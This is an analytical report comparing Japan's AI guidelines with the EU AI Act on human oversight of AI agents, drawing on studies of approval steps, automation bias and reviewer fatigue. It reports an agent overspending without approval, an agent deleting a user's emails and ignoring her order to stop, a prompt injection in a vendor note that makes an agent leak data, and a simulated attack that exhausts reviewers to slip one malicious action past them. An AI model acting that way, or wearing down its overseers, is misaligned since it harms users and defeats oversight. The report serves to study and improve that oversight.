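# Japan's AI guidelines and the EU AI Act: which makes human judgment over AI agents real

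## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means keeping a person in a position to judge what an AI system does, and to stop or undo it. Japan and the European Union both want companies to arrange this. In Japan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry publish the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), now in version 1.2, which carry no penalties. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which are those in categories subject to the Act's strictest rules, such as hiring or credit scoring.

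Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, dates that the trade federation Leaseurope sets out for its members. Nobody can yet observe the article's effect on products in use, so anyone judging it has to rely on the preparations firms are making and on what comparable laws already in force have changed.

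### An order above budget

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of reordering office furniture, with access to the company account and an instruction to spend no more than ¥200,000 per order. One night it orders ¥500,000 worth of chairs without anyone at the company seeing the order first, and the supplier accepts.

A Japanese government panel considered nearly the same case on 24 November 2026, with a consumer in place of the company. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported the details in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). A shopper asks an agent for one pair of earphones for ¥20,000 or less and authorizes it to pay, and the agent buys a ¥50,000 item. Officials divided the duties among three parties but did not settle who pays. The firm that developed the ordering function should design it properly, the firm that offers the shopping service should explain the service and design it well, and the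 shopper should manage access rights and check individual transactions.

That division is sensible but limited, because a shopper who checks every transaction gains little from a shopping agent. In the company's case, the obvious judge is the manager who holds the budget, since she knows whether the chairs are worth the overrun and has the authority to refuse it. She can refuse only if the software pauses for her approval, so the question is what rule would have required someone to build that pause.

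Software alone could have caught this error if the payment system had rejected anything above ¥200,000. Such a cap applies what engineers call least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access rights its task needs. A cap catches errors that somebody foresaw, but it would not stop three separate orders of ¥190,000 or one order of the wrong chairs.

Japan's guidelines and the EU Act also differ in which uses of AI they cover. Buying chairs is not on the EU's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have required a stop in the furniture agent's case even if it applied today. Japan's guidelines are meant for every business that develops, provides or uses AI, so they cover the purchase, but they are not binding. If the same company let an agent screen job applicants and send out the rejections, the EU duty would cover that use as well.

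### Agents and the people beside them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, such as sending, buying or deleting. The Japanese ministries added a similar definition to their guidelines in March 2026, which requires only a certain degree of autonomy. The EU's general definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also covers agents, since it includes systems whose decisions "can influence physical or virtual environments".

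An older purchasing tool would have recommended a chair and a supplier, and an employee would have placed the order. Nothing could be bought until a person acted, though nobody had to design that safeguard. An agent can place the order itself, so the safeguard disappears unless someone adds it back. In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, a personal paper published by the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, 松下 (Matsushita) describes a move from AI that people use to AI that people entrust with a task. The person sets a goal, and the agent breaks it into steps, picks its tools, works across several outside systems, and returns a result.

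An agent may make thousands of small choices in one job, and 松下 finds no settled method for picking the ones where a person's intervention would be meaningful. Even buying the chairs involves a search, a comparison, a choice of supplier, a delivery address and a payment. If the agent stops at every step, it saves no work, but if it stops only at the payment, the manager sees a total with little idea how the agent reached it.

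松下 also questions an assumption Japan and the EU share. Both scale their demands to risk, which assumes that somebody can identify the risk beforehand. But agents act in situations their designers did not foresee, and the same agent can be harmless or dangerous depending on the goal it receives and the systems it can reach. This doubt seems right for open-ended agents. It is less troubling for a purchasing agent, whose worst actions could be listed on one page.

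Hardly anyone would want a person to approve everything an AI agent does. The actions worth stopping for are consequential decisions, which are decisions or actions that seriously affect a person's rights, money, safety or opportunities, or that are hard to undo. A ¥500,000 order is consequential if the goods can't be returned and the firm is short of cash, but not if the supplier will cancel it for free.

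There are two common ways to keep a person involved:

- An **approval step** is a point at which the agent stops until a person allows the action. Engineers often call this human-in-the-loop. The chair order sits in a queue until the manager releases it.
- **Monitoring** means that a person watches an agent that keeps running, and can step in. The usual name is human-on-the-loop. The order goes out, appears on the manager's screen, and she can cancel it or switch the agent off.

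If an AI agent tries to order chairs while the manager is at lunch, an approval step holds the order until she returns, but under monitoring the purchase goes through before she sees it. Monitoring therefore suits actions that can still be reversed by the time a person notices them.

Either arrangement can exist without any judgment taking place. In this report, real human judgment means a person's review that can change the outcome because the person has the power, information, time, skill and motive to do so. Rubber-stamping is approving without judging, and one cause of it is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?* (안, 2026) reports that Park Tae-woong, of South Korea's national AI strategy committee, argued at a Seoul conference in November 2026 that firms should not escape responsibility for an agent's purchases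 just because the user pressed "confirm". This was a proposal about liability, not Korean law. The same reasoning applies to oversight, because a click doesn't show that the person exercised judgment.

### Soft law, binding law and the roles under each

Soft law means official rules of conduct that carry no legal penalty of their own. The Japanese ministries use the term themselves and say they chose this approach because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They point instead to commercial pressure, warning that a firm may lose business opportunities if society finds its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. Binding law attaches legal consequences to the rule itself, and under the EU Act authorities will be able to fine firms that breach their duties.

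The distinction between soft law and binding law is less clear than the definitions suggest. A customer can write soft law into a contract, and a court can use it as a standard for careful conduct. A binding rule that no authority enforces may change very little. Japan's position could also change. The draft topics of a government council that first met in October 2026 include contracts made by AI agents and a review of the country's AI law, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合*.

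Both systems divide duties by role, but they define "provider" differently. The Japanese ministries name three roles. An AI developer builds AI models and systems. An AI provider incorporates an AI system into an application, product or business process and offers it as a service. An AI business user uses that system or service in its business. The EU Act defines six kinds of actor, which *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps in detail, but two matter most for human oversight. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note, shortens these to developers and users. This is roughly right, though a firm that sells another company's system under its own brand is also a provider.

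| In the furniture case | Japanese guidelines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that trains the underlying model | AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, under separate rules |
| The software firm that builds the agent on that model and sells it | AI provider, and possibly AI developer as well | Provider |
| The company that buys chairs with it | AI business user | Deployer |

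So "provider" covers more in the EU AI Act than in Japan's guidelines. A company can also hold several roles at once. If the furniture buyer's own engineers built the agent, the company would be both provider and deployer under the Act.

The split matters because an approval step depends partly on screen design. The ministries note that AI developers generally handle the infrastructure for running models, while AI providers design the user interface and connect the system to existing business software. Under that division, the Japanese AI provider is mainly responsible for building the hold on the chair order. The ministries add that real cases vary. *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (総務省・経済産業省, 2026), the two ministries' summary of the latest revision, records that members of their review groups asked whether the role categories still reflect reality.

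### From a written rule to a refused order

Five steps lead from an official text to a manager who turns down an order: somebody writes a rule, a firm learns of it, the firm has a reason to follow it, the firm or its supplier changes the product, and a person then actually uses their own judgment.

A rule can fail at any of these. The text may be too loose to tell an engineer what to build, or may leave the case out, as the EU's high-risk list leaves out office chairs. The firm may never have read the rule, which is a particular worry with small businesses. The Japanese review groups raised this concern, saying that as the guidelines grow longer, the ministries need to keep newcomers such as local governments and small firms in mind.

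A firm may also know the rule and see no reason to follow it. Officials at Japan's economy ministry raised this concern in August 2025, in 経済産業省's *第１回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), slides for a study group on civil liability. They wrote that firms might not follow the governance the guidelines describe because the relation between the guidelines and liability was unclear. This is a concern rather than a measurement, but the ministry is one of the two bodies that issue the guidelines.

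A firm that is willing to change how its AI agent works may not control the software. The furniture buyer can decide that managers must approve any order above ¥200,000, but if the vendor's agent has no way to hold an order, that rule exists only in the staff handbook. Even if the vendor adds a hold, the manager might receive forty requests a day, each showing only a product code and a total, and approve them all before her first meeting.

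### What counts as evidence

Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one may be worthless for the next.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | The official text, with its scope and starting date | Speeches and press summaries |
| The firm knows of it | Surveys that reach ordinary firms as well as keen ones | Attendance at official briefings |
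| The firm has a reason to follow it | Fines, court rulings, contract terms, purchasing conditions | A ministry's expectation that firms will comply |
| The product changed | Default settings compared before and after, tests by outsiders | Policies, completed checklists, survey answers |
| A person really judges | Trials with planted errors, logs of refusals and corrections | The presence of an "approve" button |

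Evidence about the product and the person falls into a rough order of strength. The strongest comes from trials in which researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Logs from real use come next, but they are harder to interpret, because a manager who approves every order may be rubber-stamping or may have an excellent agent. Then come outside inspections of the product, which can establish that a stop exists and when it triggers, and the findings of regulators and courts, who examine real systems but usually only those that drew a complaint. A firm's own description of its product is weaker than all of these, and survey answers and general policies are the weakest.

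Policies rank so low because nothing ties them to the software. A legal department can adopt a policy on human oversight without changing what the agent does. With a survey, the person answering may also never have seen the product's settings. "We keep a human in the loop" might describe an enforced hold on every payment or a dashboard that nobody opens.

Much of the material around the Japanese guidelines is of this weaker kind. The ministries provide a checklist, a worksheet, and accounts by ten companies and one city of how they govern AI, according to the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026). These may well help a firm plan, but a completed checklist is still the firm's own report on itself.

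Better evidence about agents is scarce everywhere. Developers publish descriptions of their agents' abilities and limits, but 松下 points out that outsiders cannot confirm that these descriptions match the systems. He cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which university researchers examined 30 agents. Developers had disclosed agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of them. There were no published results of internal safety testing for 25, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

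A visible change in a product does not show why the firm made it. A vendor might add an approval step because a rule called for one, because a large customer insisted, or because an agent had recently ordered too much of something. Timing and comparison with similar products that the rule does not cover can help to separate these reasons. This is harder for Article 14, because a vendor that adds a stop in 2026 may be preparing for a duty that does not yet apply.

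## What makes a person's judgment over an agent real

Suppose the vendor adds the missing stop, so the furniture agent holds every order above ¥200,000 until the manager answers. This gives her a chance to judge each order, but to use it she needs the power to refuse, the relevant facts, enough time and skill, and a motive to object.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of four things a person needs to reduce a system's risks. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or the consequences. Epistemic access means understanding enough to recognise the risk and know how to address it. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted reviewer may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly.

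Time and skill aren't among those four conditions because their effects come through them. A reviewer with three seconds per warning can't learn what she needs to know, and a skilled one is more likely to notice a problem and act on it. Listing time and skill separately still helps because an inspector can look up a reviewer's workload and qualifications but not her self-control.

### Power to stop or change the action

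Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button. A plain-language instruction to an agent can be one too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text for the model to process, whereas a dependable approval step is outside the model, in the software that carries out its commands.

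The approval must also cover the action the agent takes. If the manager approves ten chairs and the agent then changes the order to a hundred, she has not approved the order it places. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ties each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw.

A person who is shown an agent's action may still be unable to correct it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

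### Access to the relevant facts

A single step can look harmless even when it is part of a harmful sequence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

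The researchers then measured how much the missing history matters. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each of four screen designs, judged twelve requests apiece, half of which were violations. Reviewers approved 55.0% of the violations when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth design contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence, and its reviewers approved 24.2%. More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organizing it is less certain because the estimated range for the improvement from the third design to the fourth includes zero.

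Approval prompts in real use often resemble the weakest of these designs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Adding detail also has limits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. The researchers later built a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people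 using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The pizza case suggests one remedy: draw the facts from the systems the agent acted on rather than from its own account.

### Time and attention

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The participants had a brief listing every requirement, and the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions. The participants fixed 28 of 71 defects.

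On average, they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the defects they found, so five more minutes might not have exposed the ones they missed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 judgments that pathology experts made with AI support. In 38 of them, about 7%, the expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but under pressure the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The sample was too small to support more than a descriptive analysis.

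A person's judgment over an agent depends on how much effort it takes to correct the agent, as well as how much time the person has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting took extra work. A manager who can approve an order with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it faces the same imbalance.

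*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which repeated requests lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve, and some to stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Skill

Knowing the subject helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but it does not make them safe from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from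 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The coding experiment supports the same conclusion. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the work seems to be the skill that matters, so a purchasing manager may be a better check on the furniture agent than an AI specialist with no purchasing experience.

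Training in AI doesn't fully protect a person's judgment from an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but the errors still lowered trained physicians' scores considerably.

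Other kinds of training may do more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, the odds of following it were about 60% lower for West Point participants than for the public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the cause of this difference is unclear.

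Some evidence on automation bias is more reassuring. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks from their own jobs, and the bias was much weaker in the studies of this kind that did find it. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot, so there was no sign that they copied its assessments. But that comparison included no planted errors, so it can't show how many errors physicians would have caught.

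### A motive to object

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which reviewers could overrule an AI and knew what was wrong with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

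A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from a "generic" model, which used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favor women. Those using the fair model showed no such tendency, and those using the generic model discriminated against women. But even when the model's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow machine advice, and that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

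In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Similarly, the payments rewarded picking a strong performer but not avoiding discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarized the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results also fit a narrower reading, that people are unlikely to protect an interest nobody has asked or paid them to protect.

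Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflict, as when a personnel manager must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. They also warn that a duty to explain every override could discourage people from overriding. The furniture manager is better placed because an overrun comes out of her own budget. A clerk judged on how fast orders go out has a reason to approve them all.

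Job design can change these incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying, motivating work makes reviewers more likely to want to do the job well. That seems plausible, but it is a design argument rather than a measured effect.

### The arithmetic of review

Meeting each of these conditions takes reviewers' time, which leaves less for the others. Suppose an agent takes N actions a day, a share h of them are harmful, and a reviewer catches a share d of the harmful ones. Then N·h·(1−d) harmful actions get through each day. If each review takes t hours, reviewing every action takes N·t hours a day.

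If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% are harmful, reviewers have 20 harmful actions to catch. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 45% of violations with the short description, at about 16 seconds per decision, and about 75% with the best screen, at about 33 seconds. At these rough rates, reviewing every action from short descriptions would take 8.9 hours and miss 11 harmful actions. Using the best screen would reduce the misses to 5 but take 18.3 hours, more than two people's full working day.

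A filter that sends only risky actions to the reviewer changes both results. If it flags 200 of the 2,000 actions, and those include all 20 harmful ones, the reviewer still misses 5 but needs only 1.8 hours. If the filter catches only a share f of the harmful actions, the rest go ahead without review, and the total number of harmful actions that get through becomes N·h·(1−f·d).

| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Hours a day | Harmful actions that get through, of 20 |
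|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, short description | 2,000 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Review everything, better screen | 2,000 | 18.3 | 5 |
| Filter misses none, better screen | 200 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Filter misses 2 of 20, better screen | 200 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Filter misses 10 of 20, better screen | 200 | 1.8 | 12.5 |

A good filter could realistically miss 2 of 20, since the automatic monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in their tests. If the filter misses half, more harm gets through than if someone skimmed everything. The two arrangements let through the same amount of harm when the filter catches 60%. An inspector who tests only the reviewer will overlook the effect of the filter, because the reviewer's catch rate is 75% whichever filter is used.

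The table also keeps d fixed however long the queue is, which overstates how much a tired reviewer would catch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose attention runs out. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 50 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until only 20% is left. If one such person reviews all 2,000 actions, and the 20 harmful ones are spread evenly over the day, about 15 of them get through. If the same person reviews only 200 actions picked by a filter that misses 2 of the 20, about 11 get through. Reviewing fewer actions is therefore safer in this case, even with an imperfect filter. The company would need 40 reviewers to cover all 2,000 actions without anyone going past 50.

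Turan chose these fatigue figures rather than measuring them in people. He also simulated an attacker who exhausts the reviewer with routine actions and hides one malicious action among them. When the system sent most routine actions for approval, 50 routine actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time.

Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't always improve attention. She had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, taking about eight seconds per decision. Another group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They faced an average of 11 prompts instead of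 18, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

Most of the rules people wrote required the agent to ask for permission, and when it asked, they usually said yes. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute Turan's model. But it suggests that a user's own rules can be a poor filter.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends two further measures that could help. The first is for managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it. The second is to add checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions. An undo function doesn't reduce the number of actions people miss, but it reduces the harm from each one. Some actions, such as sending an email, may be impossible to undo.

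### What an inspector can measure

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that the reviewer refuses or changes. It is easy to calculate from a log but hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many harmful proposals the reviewer approved. Suppose reviewers at two companies each check 2,000 proposed actions a day and refuse two, an override rate of 0.1%. One reviewer may have caught the only two harmful actions, while the other caught two out of 200 and approved the remaining 198.

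A high refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers are exercising real judgment either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the AI constantly, partly to favor the kinds of applicant they already preferred. If an inspector set a minimum rate, reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless orders. The rate is informative when the inspector knows which refusals were right, or when the rate changes but the agent hasn't. For example, a reviewer who refuses 3% of orders in the morning and none after four o'clock is probably getting tired.

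Time per decision can reveal rubber-stamping, but it can't establish that a reviewer exercised judgment. A log full of three-second approvals of two-page contracts is strong evidence that no one is reading them, but a long interval may mean either careful thought or a break. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers given the full log were the slowest, at 38.6 seconds, yet they approved more violations than those given the organized version, who took 33.2 seconds. Click counts don't establish judgment either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught a silent defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

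Asking reviewers how well they are doing helps little. In the same coding study, people who missed a defect rated their confidence four or five out of five 79% of the time. Yan's participants felt firmly in control under every arrangement she tested, including the one that blocked the least.

The inspector can estimate d most directly by seeding the reviewer's queue with errors. For the furniture agent, these could be an order at twice the budget, an order with the wrong delivery address, and three small orders that together exceed the cap. The system must block each seeded action even if the reviewer approves it, so that the test doesn't place real orders.

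Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 seeded errors has scored 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A firm needs a hundred or more to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.
- Errors that arrive close together keep people alert. In the coding study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they favor scattering the errors over weeks.
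- The queue needs harmless test cases too, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error.
- Some errors should enter before the risk filter. Otherwise the test measures d and leaves f unknown.

### When review makes outcomes worse

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, doubts that better measurement would fix most oversight rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, which an agency can get around by adding a person who just clicks to approve them. Others let officials overrule the algorithm or require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

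In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. This led to more detention, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's advice did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust the advice more when it was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a later review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

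Green also argues that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and then takes the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm in writing, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm.

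Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to operators who caught machine errors and to designs that helped. In one design, the system acts alone when only one answer is plausible, and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. This is similar to the risk filter above.

Much depends on whether the person knows something that the machine does not. Green's examples are mostly predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge may have no better information than the algorithm. But the furniture manager knows what her department needs and can afford. The approval experiments are closer to her situation, and review did prevent harm in them. Every violation in Hossain and colleagues' scenarios would have gone ahead without a reviewer.

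However, reviewers with the best screen also refused 14% of the harmless requests. At that rate, a reviewer who checked all 2,000 actions would wrongly refuse about 280 to stop 15 harmful ones, so the review is worthwhile only if a harmful action does about 19 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. With the filter that misses 2 of the 20 harmful actions, the reviewer wrongly refuses about 25 and stops 13 or 14, so a harmful action need only do about twice as much damage. The real figures would differ, since half the requests in the experiment were violations and people may be less suspicious when only 1% are. Still, Green's objection is much stronger against reviewing every action than against reviewing a well-chosen few.

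Defenders of human review can also point out that it makes somebody accountable for a decision, but that doesn't excuse weak review. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A clerk who approves forty orders an hour from product codes lacks at least one of these, so if the company names her as the responsible person, it is blaming someone who couldn't have made the decision differently.

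The right to contest a decision is a better reply. If an agent misreads an applicant's work history and rejects her, it doesn't help her to hear that the system is accurate on average. She needs a person who will listen and can reverse the result. Green shares the concern that people often cannot challenge automated decisions, but objects that a review after the fact puts the burden on those already harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask for one.

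That is a reason to tell applicants about the right and make it easy to use. Reviewing complaints also avoids some of the problems of a long approval queue, because there are fewer cases, the applicant supplies facts that the system lacked, and the reviewer knows from the start that something may be wrong. It suits decisions that someone can reopen, such as a rejected application, but it cannot replace a stop before a payment or a deletion, because the money or the file may be gone before anyone complains.

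## What Japan's guidelines ask for

Japan's ministries ask firms to consider making agents stop before consequential actions, but do not require it. Version 1.2 of their guidelines, dated 31 March 2026, warns that an agent acting on its own may order goods or delete files when no person meant it to, which is almost exactly the furniture agent's mistake. The guidelines then list many ways to keep people involved, but the wording leaves nearly every choice to the firm.

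The main part of the guidelines gives the aims and principles, and the appendix gives methods for putting them into practice. The appendix, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026) from the internal affairs ministry (総務省), runs to more than 190 pages. The ministries state near the start that they are not asking firms to carry out all of it as written.

### How strong the wording is

Official Japanese has several ways of telling someone to do something, and the differences are easy to lose in translation. Four of them matter here, from strongest to weakest:

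| Japanese wording | Meaning | What the ministries use it for |
|---|---|---|
| すべきである (*subeki de aru*) | should | Avoiding harm to anyone's life, body or property |
| 重要である (*jūyō de aru*) | it is important to | Avoiding harm to people's minds or the environment; choosing which matters need human judgment |
| 期待される (*kitai sareru*) | we expect | Bringing in human judgment to keep AI-based decisions fair |
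| 検討する (*kentō suru*) | consider | Using AI in a way that brings in human judgment at suitable times |

None of these creates a legal duty, but some are much easier to satisfy than others. The guidelines use their strongest wording for the harm a firm should avoid, and weaker wording for the human involvement that might prevent it. If a firm's AI injures someone, the firm has plainly not done what it "should", but a firm that discusses approval steps, decides they would slow the product down and ships without them has still "considered" human judgment.

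Many of the most concrete suggestions have no verb of obligation. They are items in lists of "specific methods", such as "building a mechanism that brings in human judgment", and the ministries note that these methods are only examples. The ministries use firmer language elsewhere. In a footnote on physical AI, which senses and acts through machines such as robots, they write that a mechanism to avoid collecting or keeping unneeded information is necessary (必要がある).

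### When AI judges people

The ministries put human judgment under fairness, one of ten principles that apply to all three roles. Their English summary, the *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), tells firms to "consider implementing timely human interventions, rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". The Japanese sentence also asks firms only to consider this, and both versions aim to prevent unfair results. The principle matters little for the furniture agent, because ordering the wrong chairs is not unfair to anyone in this sense. It matters much more if the company's agent screens job applicants.

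In the appendix, the ministries give AI developers three kinds of case for bringing in human judgment:

- A statistical forecast is difficult because the outcome is very uncertain.
- The decision needs a reason that people can accept, for instance because it seriously affects a particular person or group.
- Discrimination is foreseeable, for instance because the training data contain social bias against a minority.

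The list ends with "etc.", so other cases can qualify. The ministries "expect" developers to bring in human judgment, which is a little firmer than asking them to consider it. An agent that rejects job applicants could fall under all three headings, but an agent that buys chairs fits none of them well. The list suits systems that score people or predict their behavior better than it suits systems that take actions. It is also aimed at developers, who are the furthest removed from the screen where someone approves an agent's actions. A developer who trains a general model may not know whether a customer will use it to buy furniture or to hire people.

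The guidelines give AI providers and AI business users a different list, made up of eight factors for deciding whether a person needs to judge. Four concern the decision: whose rights are at stake and what those people want, how much protection the matter needs, how much the decision needs a convincing reason, and how likely discrimination is. The other four concern whether the AI or a person would judge better: how reliable the AI is compared with a person, how uncertain its forecasts are, how much time a person would have, and how capable that person is likely to be.

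A firm could cite some of these factors to justify leaving out human review if the AI is more reliable than the person, or if the person would have no time to think. That is reasonable where a reviewer would only add errors, as in some of the cases Green describes. But the list treats the time available as fixed, although a designer can often create more by making the agent wait.

The ministries also recognize that having a person present is not enough. Where a person is to make the final decision, they advise firms to settle beforehand what that person will judge, based on explanations from the AI. Providers should supply the information people need to judge properly, and business users should acquire the necessary knowledge and skill. This advice covers two of the conditions for real human judgment, information and skill, but the passage does not mention the reviewer's workload or motive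 to object.

Relying on the AI's explanations is a weakness. In their advice to developers, the ministries themselves warn that a language model asked for its reasons produces a result and a justification that fit together plausibly, but does not reveal the logic by which it reached the result. A hiring manager who reads only the agent's stated reasons for a rejection may therefore learn little about why it rejected the applicant.

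### The clause on evaluating a person or group

The most direct clause on human judgment applies to business users that use AI output as a reference when evaluating a particular person or group. The business user should notify those people that it is using AI and follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency. If they ask, it should also account for the evaluation "under reasonable human judgment" and with automation bias in mind.

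This clause is firmer than the fairness principle because it uses the plain verbs "notify," "follow" and "account for." But the phrase about human judgment grammatically belongs to the duty to account for the evaluation, and the sentence does not explicitly require a person to make or confirm the evaluation itself. The sensible reading is that someone must have judged the case before the company can account for it, though a company could choose to read the clause more narrowly.

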